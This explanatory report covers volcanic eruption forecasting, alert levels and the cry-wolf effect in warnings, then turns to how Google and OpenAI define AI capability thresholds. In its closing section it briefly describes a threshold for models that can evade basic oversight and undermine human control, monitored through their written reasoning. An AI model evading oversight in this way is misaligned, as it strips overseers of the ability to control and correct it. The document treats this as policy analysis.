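| The eruption scores 3 | Sizes of past eruptions | 0.15 | 0.038 |
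| It produces a pyroclastic flow | Past eruptions of this size | 0.9 | 0.034 |
| The flow heads north | Shape of the crater rim, which is lower on the west | 0.3 | 0.010 |
| The flow travels 10 kilometres | Distances that flows reached elsewhere | 0.2 | 0.002 |

The chance that such a flow reaches the town is therefore about 1 in 500. If a resident has a 50% chance of getting out in time and a 95% chance of dying if caught, the risk of death is about 1 in 1,000. Newhall and Hoblitt compare this to the risk of a dangerous job such as logging.

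The 50% chance that the magma erupts comes from Bayes' theorem, which updates a probability when new evidence arrives. In any one year this volcano has a 2% chance of erupting. With *E* for an eruption and *U* for unrest caused by magma,

P(*E* given *U*) = P(*U* given *E*) P(*E*) / [P(*U* given *E*) P(*E*) + P(*U* given no *E*) P(no *E*)]

Unrest accompanied every eruption, so P(*U* given *E*) is 1. It also occurred in 8 of the 392 years without an eruption. The probability of an eruption given unrest is therefore 0.02/(0.02 + 0.02), or 50%, which is 25 times the ordinary yearly probability of 2%. If unrest had occurred in 72 of the years without an eruption instead of 8, the probability would be only 10%. Observatories therefore need good records of unrest that did not lead to an eruption, but Newhall and Hoblitt found that such episodes often go unreported or stay in unpublished files.

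A rare branch can add more risk than a likely one. An eruption scoring 4 or more has a probability of only 0.05, but its flows would probably cross the northern rim (about 0.8) and reach the town (0.7). If it produces a flow as often as the smaller eruption does, it adds a 0.6% chance of a flow reaching the town, three times what the smaller eruption adds. Together, the two sizes give a chance of about 0.8%.

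Now suppose a team measures hundreds of tonnes of sulphur dioxide a day coming from the volcano, which is strong evidence of magma. The probability of magma rises from 0.5 to nearly 1, and the danger to the town doubles to about 1.7%. If that figure applies to the period an evacuation would cover, this one measurement has raised the danger above the 1% trigger that Marzocchi and Woo calculated for Campi Flegrei. Finding no gas would be weaker evidence against magma, because groundwater can absorb the gas for months, as it did before Mount St. Helens erupted in 1980.

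The final estimate is rough. Newhall and Hoblitt could change it more than tenfold by deliberately raising or lowering their assumptions, though under assumptions they considered likely, it usually varied by no more than tenfold. Geologists at Mount St. Helens hesitated to give such uncertain figures, but officials and loggers said any number from a geologist would be better than their own guess.

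A Bayesian event tree gives each step a range of probabilities instead of one. Eight eruptions in 16 episodes suggest a probability of 50%, but with so few episodes, the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 72%. With 80 eruptions in 160 episodes, the range would be about 42% to 58%. Scientists start with a range based on past eruptions and similar volcanoes, then revise it as readings arrive. They can also count a reading as partly abnormal, so that the estimate doesn't jump when the reading crosses a threshold, such as 30 earthquakes in a day. An official can compare the average probability with the trigger for evacuation and use the width of the range to judge how much new evidence might change that average.

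Event trees are often more useful to scientists than to officials. The US Volcano Disaster Assistance Program, which helps other countries during volcanic crises, uses them mainly to structure discussion among scientists and document their data, according to *Use of Bayesian event trees in semi-quantitative volcano eruption forecasting*.

### Guadeloupe and the weighting of experts

Many steps in a tree have so little data that experts have to estimate the numbers, and they may disagree. La Soufrière, on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, had been restless for months when steam explosions began in July 1976. The volcanologist Haroun Tazieff concluded that heated groundwater was driving the explosions and that people could stay. Others, including Claude Allègre and Robert Brousse, feared an eruption of magma. An analysis of the ash reported fresh volcanic glass, a sign of magma, which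 seemed to support them. On August 15 the prefect, who represented the French state on the island, ordered more than 70,000 people to leave. They were away for months, but no major eruption followed. Later work showed that the report of fresh glass was mistaken.

The authorities were thinking of Martinique, another French island, where an eruption killed as many as 29,000 people in 1902. Aspinall (2006) writes in *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* that they put avoiding casualties above almost everything else. The scientists argued in public with each other, journalists and politicians, and volcanology lost credibility.

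Misreading the ash was an error, but the lack of an eruption does not show that evacuating was also a mistake. Newhall and Hoblitt cite a later worldwide count in which about 40% of steam-driven eruptions were associated with an eruption of magma. That count doesn't measure how many were large enough to destroy a town, but Tazieff's confidence was hard to justify even without the glass.

The experience led Aspinall and Woo to propose in 1994 that volcanologists adopt a formal procedure for collecting and combining their opinions, known as expert elicitation. The following year the Soufrière Hills volcano began erupting on Montserrat, a nearby British island with about 12,000 people, and scientists there became the first to use such a procedure in a volcanic emergency. They used a version called the Classical Model, developed at Delft University of Technology.

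Before judging the volcano, each expert answers "seed" questions from the same field whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. With 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one true answer below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value.

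Calibration alone would reward an expert who gave uselessly wide ranges, so the method also scores how informative the ranges are. Hanea and Nane explain in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that the two scores combine to determine each expert's weight. Suppose three experts put the chance of an explosion at 10%, 20% and 50%, and their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The combined estimate is 17%, compared with 27% with equal weights. Experts get no extra weight for being famous or outspoken, and they give their estimates separately, which makes it harder for one person to sway the group.

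*Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015) covers 17 years of these assessments. The scientists usually met every six months and judged 10 to 30 scenarios, mostly for the coming year. Aspinall and Wadge checked 110 of the probabilities against what happened, using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. If an event does not happen, a 20% forecast scores 0.04 and a 50% forecast scores 0.25. Of the 75 forecasts about threats to life, 83% beat an "uninformed" baseline.

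That is encouraging, but the bar was fairly low, and the test doesn't show whether weighting the experts worked better than simply averaging them. It is also unclear how much the committee influenced decisions. Most changes to the island's danger zones fitted the assessed risk, but Aspinall and Wadge could link few, if any, to its specific advice, partly because officials never formally explained their reasons. In June 1997, before the regular assessments began, a pyroclastic flow caught a number of people inside the exclusion zone, and 19 people were killed. The volcano had killed nobody else by the time Aspinall and Wadge wrote.

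### Nevado del Ruiz and Pinatubo

A forecast saves lives only if people act on it. Nevado del Ruiz, an ice-capped volcano in Colombia, became restless about a year before its eruption on November 13, 1985. The town of Armero stood on mudflow deposits from earlier eruptions. In October 1985, Colombian scientists published a hazard map showing the town in the path of future mudflows. Some officials and journalists called the map alarmist, and the authorities were reluctant to pay for an evacuation that might prove unnecessary.

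On the afternoon of November 13, ash fell on Armero. Emergency officials discussed evacuating, but residents heard messages telling them to stay calm and remain indoors. The main eruption began soon after 9 p.m. It was modest, but it melted part of the ice cap, and mudflows reached the town about two and a half hours later. The disaster killed more than 25,000 people, according to the National Academies' *Forecasting Eruptions* (2017).

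The National Academies count this as a forecasting failure because government agencies did not forecast the main hazard and give guidance in time. But the map had already identified that hazard, so the larger failure was that nobody had agreed what would trigger an evacuation or who would order it. Higher ground was within walking distance, so even a very small chance of a mudflow would have justified spending the night there. Officials instead treated a costly evacuation and waiting for certainty as their only options.

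Scientists had much less time at Pinatubo. Steam explosions began on April 2, 1991, and the largest eruption came on June 15. Many residents and officials doubted that a mountain with no eruption in living memory was dangerous, and the scientists feared raising a false alarm. They showed officials a video of what pyroclastic flows and mudflows do, and used event trees along with the alert scale and hazard map. Philippine authorities widened the evacuation zone in stages as the unrest grew. On June 10, the US Air Force moved about 14,500 people out of Clark Air Base, two days before the first large explosion.

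By the time of Pinatubo's main eruption, the evacuation zone extended 40 kilometres from the volcano. The National Academies regard the forecast as a success, though they put the deaths at about 800. Collapsing roofs and mudflows caused most of these deaths. A typhoon had soaked the falling ash, making it much heavier on roofs. The evacuation succeeded partly because the volcano was "relatively 'well behaved'", as the National Academies put it, with earthquakes, gas and explosions that intensified in a recognisable order. The staged evacuation might have been too late if Pinatubo had gone from weak unrest to its largest eruption in a day.

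### Campi Flegrei's long yellow alert

At Campi Flegrei, officials have had to manage unrest that neither ends nor clearly leads to an eruption. The volcano last erupted in 1538. Between 1982 and 1984, the ground under the port of Pozzuoli rose by about 1.8 metres, and there were thousands of earthquakes. Scientists disagreed, and still do, about how much of the uplift was due to magma and how much to hot water and gas. After a magnitude 4.0 earthquake damaged buildings in October 1983, the government moved about 40,000 people out of the town. The uplift stopped at the end of 1984 without an eruption, but many residents settled in a new district and never returned to their old homes.

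The evacuation was a false alarm in that no eruption followed, but it also moved people out of buildings that earthquakes had weakened. Those buildings were dangerous whether or not the volcano erupted. A count of evacuations without eruptions would not include this benefit.

The ground at Campi Flegrei started rising again in 2005. In December 2012 Italy's Civil Protection Department raised the alert level from green to yellow, the second of four levels. By mid-2025 the ground had risen about 1.4 metres since 2005, and two magnitude 4.6 earthquakes had struck that year, the strongest in four decades. The level was still yellow, so residents could not tell from the colour that the unrest had grown from fairly quiet uplift to earthquakes strong enough to drive people from their homes.

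The higher levels are much more disruptive. Under the national plan, orange means emptying hospitals and helping residents who choose to leave, and red means moving about 500,000 people within 72 hours. Newhall and Hoblitt report that only one or two in ten episodes of unrest at large volcanoes with silica-rich magma lead to an eruption of magma. If a 15% chance of eruption were spread evenly over 20 years, the chance in any given week would be about 0.014%, far too low to justify emptying a city.

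As in Auckland, the clearest evidence may come too late to use. Newhall and Hoblitt note that the ground at Campi Flegrei rose by tens of centimetres per hour only in the final hours before magma erupted. If officials ordered an evacuation on weaker evidence, the unrest might subside or continue for months. Moving to orange has the same problem on a smaller scale, because nobody knows how long the hospitals would have to stay empty.

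In 2023 the Italian government ordered a separate plan for the earthquakes and uplift, including checks on vulnerable buildings. This seems a sensible way to use a long period at a middle alert level, because officials can deal with the damage already happening without having to announce that an eruption is closer.

### Standing down

Lowering an alert level can be harder than raising it, because whoever lowers it may be blamed if the volcano then erupts. In 2008 Fearnley attended a meeting about whether to lower the alert level at Mount St. Helens from yellow to green. Many of the scientists thought the volcano was no longer active, but some data suggested otherwise. The scientist in charge kept the level at yellow and arranged to review the evidence a month later. A senior scientist in Alaska told Fearnley that observatories "probably tend to stay at colours for longer than we should".

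Caution about standing down is reasonable when unrest can pause before an eruption, but staff and officials told Fearnley and Beaven that a level above green loses its meaning if it stays the same for too long. One emergency manager compared this to the US government's colour-coded terrorism alerts, which people learned to ignore because they rarely changed. Evacuees may also return before officials end the evacuation. Newhall and Hoblitt describe this at Tungurahua in Ecuador, where an eruption did not come soon enough to keep people away.

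The one-month review at Mount St. Helens was a useful safeguard because someone had to renew the decision to stay at yellow. It would have been stronger if the scientists had also agreed on what evidence would be enough to return to green. Without such a rule, scientists can keep an alert in place indefinitely because of a single ambiguous reading.

### Who should choose the level

In Italy, officials rather than scientists formally choose the alert level. In *Rational volcanic hazard forecasts and the use of volcanic alert levels* (2017), Papale, of Italy's National Institute of Geophysics and Volcanology, argues that scientists should stop choosing levels where a volcano threatens a large city. Papale points out that a volcano does not move through four or five distinct states, and that dividing its behaviour into levels is useful only because people act when the level changes. A scientist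 who raises the level is therefore deciding that people should act, even if the scale contains no instructions, and in most countries scientists have no public mandate to decide that.

Papale also objects to the wording of alert levels. Terms such as "elevated" and "imminent" leave scientists to decide how much is enough to qualify, and a single level doesn't show how unsure they are. Papale would have scientists publish probabilities with their uncertainties. Officials would then weigh costs and politics and set the probabilities at which they would act, which they could call alert levels. Scientists calculated such probabilities in a 2014 exercise at Campi Flegrei, where one group invented monitoring data and scientists used a Bayesian event tree to calculate the weekly probability of an eruption.

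Papale makes exceptions for aviation, where diverting a flight is cheap and pilots need a quick signal, and for volcanoes that threaten few people. The argument therefore concerns places such as Naples and Auckland, where a mistaken evacuation would be extremely expensive.

Fearnley and Beaven reply that scientists cannot keep to pure science when they explain a danger to people who must respond to it. Scientists have to know what officials need, and officials have to understand how the scientists reached their view. Fearnley and Beaven cite 93 interviews conducted by Fearnley, in which observatory staff and users of the alerts mostly described an alert level as a flag that prompts busy people to pay attention and start talking. One programme manager called it "the excuse to get into communications and dialogue".

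The interviews also support part of Papale's case. Scientists said an alert level described the volcano, but officials used it to judge how urgent the situation was and how many staff they needed. Fearnley and Beaven share Papale's concern about the position this puts scientists in. They blame trying to fit a complicated situation onto a single scale, and recommend more discussion between scientists and officials instead of a stricter division of roles. Their evidence comes only from the United States, where the observatories belong to an agency with a duty to serve the public, so scientists elsewhere might see their role differently.

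Both sides want scientists and officials to work together for years before a crisis. They disagree mainly over who turns a probability into an action. Papale is right that this requires a judgement about acceptable losses, which volcanology cannot supply. Marzocchi, Leonard and Anderson (2025), in *State of volcanic eruption forecasting*, likewise say that a probability threshold has no scientific value in itself, but add that no protocols yet set out who contributes what to the decision. If scientists gave up alert levels before officials had agreed on triggers, a town could have a precise probability but no plan for acting on it, as happened with the map at Armero.

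### Pressure on the people who choose

US policy is to base the alert level on volcanic activity alone, but nearly every scientist Fearnley interviewed in the US volcano programme discussed the role of risk to people. In 1997 the scientist in charge at Long Valley, California, came close to raising the level during significant unrest. The nearby Mammoth Mountain ski resort was due to host a women's World Cup downhill race later that week. The scientist waited a few hours and the activity subsided. The race was not the deciding factor, but the scientist said such things "inevitably influence what you decide".

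Expense can also discourage scientists from raising the alert level. Airlines often reroute flights when the aviation code reaches orange or red, and the extra fuel is expensive. Scientists told Fearnley that some erupting volcanoes do not get an orange or red code because they pose little risk to aircraft. Moving to orange also requires most US observatories to staff a 24-hour watch, which takes people away from other work. On the ground, emergency managers may have tied a drastic response to a particular level, which gives scientists a reason to avoid that level if they think the response is excessive.

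Other pressures push the alert level up. One scientist said an observatory might ignore a small burst of activity that affected nobody, but would have to respond to the same burst if a pilot reported it. Some scientists resist such pressure. A senior scientist in Alaska said the observatory would go to orange when the evidence called for it, regardless of the economic effect on users. Interviews can show that staff feel these pressures, but can't establish how often the pressures changed a level.

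Fear of being wrong also causes delay. A US alert level is a formal warning with legal standing, and some users said this discourages observatories from issuing one until they are more certain. Officials often wanted the information sooner, even if it was uncertain. A US Forest Service official recalled that during the 2004 unrest at Mount St. Helens, people debated the wording of a statement before anyone had told the staff closest to the volcano that something had changed. An informal telephone call can spread the information sooner, but it only reaches people on the call list.

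Papale's system would relieve scientists of the formal decision, but some of the pressure would remain. If officials had promised to evacuate a city at a 10% probability, a scientist choosing between 9% and 11% would know that only the higher number would trigger an evacuation. The procedure on Montserrat offers some protection, because each expert gives an estimate separately and the organiser combines them by a fixed rule. One expert could still skew an estimate, but would have less control over the result than a scientist who sets the alert level alone.

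## What false alarms do to trust and response

Scientists and officials often hesitate to warn because they expect people to ignore the next warning if this one proves false. Researchers call this drop in response the cry-wolf effect, or false alarm effect. If the effect is large, each false alarm makes later warnings less useful, and an agency should set its warning threshold higher than it would if it considered only the direct harms.

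In laboratory experiments described in *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened volunteers with an electric shock, cancelled it, and later threatened them again. Their physical signs of fear were weaker the second time. Breznitz also varied the pacing of the warnings, the stated probability of the threat and whether people could protect themselves. Because the researcher decides who gets a false alarm, an experiment like this can show cause and effect. But Breznitz mainly measured fear, and someone who is less afraid may still take shelter.

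### Tornado deaths and false alarm ratios

Tornado warnings provide much more evidence, because the US National Weather Service issues many of them and about three-quarters are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the false alarm ratio in each area. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries were 14% to 32% higher. They also estimated that a fall in the national ratio over the period had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

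These results held when they measured the ratio over different areas and periods, and they controlled for other influences such as tornado strength. However, they had no data on what people did after a warning. Places with many false alarms could also have had weaker houses or fewer shelters, and a regression can only adjust for measured differences.

Even if the effect is real, it is a poor argument for issuing fewer warnings. Simmons and Sutter found that longer warning times reduced casualties by about as much as lower false alarm ratios did. They concluded that the weather service could not save lives by accepting more missed tornadoes to reduce false alarms, or by accepting more false alarms to miss fewer tornadoes.

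### What people notice and what they do

False alarms can presumably make people ignore warnings only if people notice them. To check whether they do, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone between 2008 and 2010 for *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*. They called households within about a month of each of 17 storms or warnings and asked how common false alarms were locally, on a scale from 1 to 10. About 65% answered 1 or 2, although more than half of all tornado warnings had been false in most of these areas. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers found that the actual share of false warnings in a county did not predict how common its residents thought false alarms were.

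But the actual ratio did predict what they had done. Based on the published coefficients, residents of a county with a ratio ten percentage points higher had about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action, and about 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing. If residents would otherwise have split evenly between sheltering and doing nothing, the share sheltering would fall from 50% to 38%.

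Trainor and colleagues call this the first quantitative evidence of a direct link between the false alarm ratio and protective action, and they urge significant caution. Only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part. A bigger weakness is that the 804 participants came from only 17 events, each in one county, so there were at most 17 different ratios to compare. The events ranged from false alarms to a tornado in the second-highest strength category, but the regression did not control for storm strength. If the counties with high ratios had milder storms, their residents had less reason to shelter.

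Lim, Liu and Egnoto, in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such link in four surveys of about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States in 2016. On average, respondents estimated the local false alarm ratio at 39%, but it was about 87%. Their estimates were unrelated to the actual ratio, which did not predict whether they had acted on a warning.

Trainor and colleagues found that a false alarm ratio ten points higher reduced the odds of acting by 18%. The surveys that found no effect would probably have detected one that large, since their margins of error imply a reduction of at most about 3% in one pair of surveys and 6% in the other. The results may differ because of the region or the timing of the questions. Lim and colleagues asked about a past tornado, which could have come before many of the false alarms in their five-year count.

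Contrary to the cry-wolf effect, Lim and colleagues found that people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. Their odds of acting were about 8% higher for each ten-point increase in how common they thought false alarms were. Cause and effect may be reversed, since someone who takes shelter at every warning has more reason to remember the false ones. In another survey they cite, of students in Nebraska, those who thought false alarms were common were less likely to seek shelter.

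The southeastern residents also had mixed feelings about false alarms. After one, 58% expected to be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 44% expected to be more critical of them. They reported much more relief and gratitude than during the warning, and no more anger. Their predictions about their own behaviour may not hold when another warning comes.

*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) examined whether trust links warning errors to people's response. People who thought the warning system was inaccurate trusted the weather service less, and people with less trust were less likely to choose protective action in response to a hypothetical warning. The study also matched people's answers with the official record of warnings and tornadoes, and found that their views of accuracy depended partly on what had happened where they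 lived. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2013) described a similar matching exercise with 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions.

A record of false alarms could plausibly change how people perceive warnings, then how much they trust them, and then how they act. But the effect can weaken at each step, and the evidence for the last step is only what people said they intended to do. Most of the tornado evidence would fit a modest cry-wolf effect, but a large one would be hard to reconcile with the southeastern surveys. Experience with hurricanes also suggests that the effect has limits, even though evacuating is a much greater burden than sheltering in a bathroom. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) cites field research in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily would evacuate again.

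### The road-salting experiment

Unlike the tornado researchers, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) could control how many false alarms people received, because their study, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, used a computer game, which LeClerc's dissertation describes in detail. They analysed the decisions of 354 psychology students, each running a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Each night, students saw the forecast low temperature and chose whether to spend $1,000 on salting the roads. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell below freezing, they paid a $5,000 penalty, so the break-even probability of freezing was 20%.

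Most students also received advice from a computer aid, which recommended salt whenever the probability of freezing reached a trigger. Different groups had different triggers, and some students saw the probability as well as the advice. A control group saw only the temperature forecast. It froze on 18 of the 60 nights:

| Trigger | Salt advised | False alarms | Missed freezes | Cost if always followed | Compliance, advice alone | Compliance, advice and probability |
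|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 nights | 38 (68%) | 0 | $56,000 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 45 nights | 29 (64%) | 2 | $55,000 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 30 nights | 18 (60%) | 6 | $60,000 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 15 nights | 8 (53%) | 11 | $70,000 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The compliance score compares how often a group's decisions matched the advice with how often the control group's decisions would have matched it. A score of 1.00 means the advice made no difference.

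With both formats combined, compliance was 1.16 at the 20% trigger and 1.05 at the 10% trigger. Nine extra false alarms in 60 nights had removed about two-thirds of the aid's influence. This looks like a cry-wolf effect, but students may have stopped paying attention without feeling let down by the false alarms. At the 10% trigger, the aid recommended salt on all but four nights, and students may have noticed that its advice contained very little information.

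Raising the trigger above the optimal level reduced false alarms but did not help. Among students who saw only the advice, compliance was practically the same with a 30% trigger as with a 20% trigger. Lim and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence against a cry-wolf effect, which is fair for this comparison but not for the one between 10% and 20%. The 40% trigger had the lowest false alarm ratio, but the aid missed 11 of the 18 freezes and its advice had no influence.

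Giving students the probability worked better than changing the trigger. At the 20% trigger, it raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and improved their decisions. The control group's choices had an expected cost of $1,084 a night, compared with $920 for someone who always followed the best advice. Advice alone reduced the cost to $1,050, about a fifth of the possible saving, while adding a probability reduced it to $991, more than half.

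The Society for Risk Analysis's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) quotes LeClerc and Joslyn as calling false alarms "a subtle contributing factor" when people ignore warnings. That description seems about right for this experiment. It has the control that the tornado studies lack, but the students risked virtual money and learned every morning whether the advice had been correct. People near a volcano may wait decades for such feedback. The experiment also covered only false alarm ratios between 53% and 68%, so it can't show how people would react to the 99% that a well-set trigger could produce in Auckland.

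### Probabilities, explanations and cancellation

Stating a probability can backfire when the probability is low. In an earlier version of the salting game, salting was cheaper on average whenever the chance of freezing was above about 17%. But when the chance was between about 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature forecast, probably because they thought a one-in-five chance was too small to act on. The probability that triggers a volcano evacuation can be far lower, so telling people only that there is a 1% chance of an eruption might persuade many of them to stay at home.

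The remedy is to give the probability along with a recommended action. LeClerc found that this combination led to the best decisions overall. The advice helped most at low probabilities, where people were least likely to take precautions on their own.

Explanations have been less effective. Telling some of LeClerc's students how the aid worked out its advice, and that following it would benefit them in the long run, made no difference. Explaining why a particular warning turned out to be false may be more useful. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen, such as a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35% described a warning without good cause, and a few of them thought forecasters were lying.

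The weather service could correct some of these beliefs, but Trainor and colleagues found that it had no official way to tell the public that a warning had been false, or why. LeClerc also cites a study of car alarms in which drivers tolerated false alarms better when they could recognise the cause. That is encouraging, but residents have to rely on the forecaster's explanation, while drivers can often see at once what set off the alarm.

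Cancelling a false alarm promptly reduces disruption because people can go back to what they were doing. Japan withdrew its magnitude 9.9 earthquake alert after eight minutes, for example. Prompt cancellation does not necessarily preserve trust, however. A survey after a false earthquake alert can show whether people were angry or still wanted the service, but not what they will do next time. To find that out, researchers would have to wait for the next real alert and compare the responses of people who had received the false one with those of people who had not.

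### Trust after a missed event

Missed events can damage trust as well. Ripberger and colleagues studied both kinds of error and, according to Lim and colleagues' summary, found that each reduced trust. In the salting game, the aid that missed most of the freezes had even less influence than the one that recommended salt almost every night. Students' trust ratings did not fall with their compliance. On a scale from 1 to 6, average trust was 2.76 at the 40% trigger and 2.63 at the 20% trigger. An agency that relies on satisfaction surveys could therefore conclude that fewer false alarms had improved its warnings, even though people were using them less.

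The effect of missed events is harder to measure outside the laboratory. Trainor and colleagues included one missed event, a tornado in the Bronx in July 2010, but completed only 17 interviews there. The people most harmed by a missed event may be dead or have moved away, so a survey of remaining residents can understate the effect.

The break-even rule can include both losses of trust. As before, *C* is the cost of acting and *eL* is the loss that acting would avert. Let *T* be the future harm from lost trust if the agency warns and nothing happens, and *M* the future harm from lost trust if it fails to warn and the event occurs. Acting is then cheaper on average when

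*P* > (*C* + *T*) / (*eL* + *T* + *M*)

Suppose a response costs $1 million and averts $40 million in losses. Ignoring trust, it is worth making if the probability of the event is above 2.5%. If a false alarm also does $1 million of harm by making later warnings less effective, the break-even probability rises to 4.9%. If a missed event also does $20 million of harm by damaging trust, it falls to 3.3%. An agency that counts only the trust it loses through false alarms will therefore set its trigger too high.

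### When the issuer becomes slower to warn

A false alarm can also make the agency's staff more reluctant to warn, because they have to deal with angry businesses and politicians. This can happen even if the public would respond just as well next time. A survey of residents would not detect this reluctance, which would appear in the record as later or fewer warnings.

Tornado forecasters have adopted "a higher threshold for warning" in recent years, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. The article also reports on the tornado that killed 158 people in Joplin, Missouri, in May 2011, despite timely and accurate warnings. The weather service found that residents had become desensitised to sirens. Lim and colleagues note that since 2012 the false alarm ratio has fallen, but so have warning times and the share of tornadoes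 that get a warning. Forecasters mostly exchanged false alarms for missed tornadoes. Given how uncertain the cry-wolf effect is, the public may have lost more protection through missed tornadoes than it gained through greater trust in warnings.

A false alarm can also make an issuer repair its system without raising the trigger, as USGS did after the false Nevada earthquake alert.

The response to a 1982 volcano notice for Long Valley was more disruptive. Long Valley is a large volcanic depression in eastern California that contains the ski resort of Mammoth Lakes. Four earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck the area in May 1980, and scientists then found that the ground had risen. After two more years of earthquake swarms, USGS issued a Notice of Potential Volcanic Hazard on May 28, 1982, according to *Tilt measurements at Long Valley caldera, California, May-August 1982* (1982). This was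 the Friday before Memorial Day weekend.

The notice was the lowest of three levels, below a watch and a warning, and no eruption followed. USGS had prepared a careful report to go with it, but a Los Angeles Times reporter learned of the notice and apparently published the news first, according to the geology blog Geotripper (2022). The Los Angeles Times (1995) later reported that the notice and the earthquakes together had hurt tourism and the property market and angered local businesses.

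The notice hurt Mammoth Lakes partly because people outside the town took the danger seriously, though the episode is sometimes treated as a cry-wolf story. Visitors stayed away, which was perhaps too strong a response to the lowest level of warning. Residents were angry about what the notice had cost them. USGS never issued a second, more urgent warning during that crisis, so it is unknown whether residents would have ignored one.

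In January 1983, a large earthquake swarm included two of magnitude 5.3. Scientists thought the swarm looked much like those before the 1980 eruption of Mount St. Helens and were about to move to a watch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Volcanic Hazard Downgraded at Mammoth*, but they did not. In 1984 USGS replaced the three alert levels with two, an informal and a formal alert, and then declared that an eruption was not an immediate threat to public safety.

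The earlier backlash may have made USGS more cautious, but the timing doesn't prove it. By the summer of 1984 there were far fewer earthquakes and the ground was deforming less, so scientists had good reason to lower the alert regardless. Changing the scale at the same time made it harder for residents to tell how much of the downgrade came from changes in the volcano and how much from the new definitions. The scientist in charge's comments about the 1997 ski race are better evidence of such pressure at Long Valley.

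USGS also changed how it dealt with the town. It drew up a colour-coded alert scale with California's emergency office, which helped decide what each level meant. David Hill, a USGS geophysicist, kept travelling from Menlo Park to Mammoth Lakes and took stacks of the pamphlet "Living With a Restless Volcano" to schools and county officials. Anyone could check the current alert status on a regularly updated web page. John Ewert, who headed the Cascades Volcano Observatory, credited Hill's campaign with changing how people saw the scientists, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A volcano near Mammoth Lakes didn't erupt in 1982* (2022).

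It took more than a decade of frequent meetings between scientists and officials for local people to accept the hazard. During that time residents also felt many more earthquakes, and in 1990 carbon dioxide from magma began seeping out of the ground at Mammoth Mountain, so it is impossible to tell how much of the change was due to the meetings.

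## How AI companies and laws define capability thresholds

When a volcano becomes restless, scientists choose the alert level, officials order any evacuation, and local businesses bear much of the cost. An AI company is in all three positions. It writes the thresholds, tests its own models, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and loses sales if it has. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document explaining how they set and apply their thresholds. Governments have begun to require such documents but mostly let the companies set the thresholds.

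### Google's alert thresholds

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, centers on the Critical Capability Levels that Google DeepMind introduced in 2024. To set one, staff choose a route to severe harm, such as a poorly funded group making a biological weapon, and work out the minimum capabilities a model would need. The current levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, and the acceleration or automation of AI research.

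Google sets an alert threshold a little below each critical level to catch models that could reach that level before the next full assessment. How big this buffer needs to be depends on how fast models improve. For example, if models gain 10 points on a test between assessments, the alert threshold has to be at least 10 points below the critical score, or 20 points if they improve twice as fast. Google gives no figure for the buffer, but says it may test more often or adjust the alert threshold if progress makes the buffer too small.

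When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, which usually consists of safeguards. If they judge the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant, they may move the alert threshold instead. That makes sense if the threshold was badly placed, but it also allows a company that wants to release a model to move the threshold after the model has reached it. Outsiders could tell which had happened only if Google published the old and new values with its reasons.

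In April 2026 Google introduced the Tracked Capability Level, which sits below its critical levels and covers harm that would be significant but not severe. One such level covers weapons. Another covers a model that understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. This trigger is precautionary, and the response is fairly light. Google assesses the risk periodically and adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning, if the risk is too high. A critical level also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the company has reduced the severe risk to an acceptable level.

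Google does not specify most safeguards in advance and may choose them only when a model reaches the capability level. It does recommend how well to protect a model's weights, using a scale from the research institute RAND. It recommends level 4 on that scale for a model that could fully automate an AI research team, but stresses that the whole industry would have to adopt this. Google requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model outside the company, but not for internal use or further development.

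### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, and it has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice with basic training meaningfully more help in making a known weapon than the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new weapon, or can do all the engineering without a human.

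At the High threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before release and strong security during development. For self-improvement, High requires only the security. At Critical, the safeguards must also cover development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what protections would be good enough. Of the three companies' policies, this comes closest to an automatic halt, though OpenAI would write the standard for ending it.

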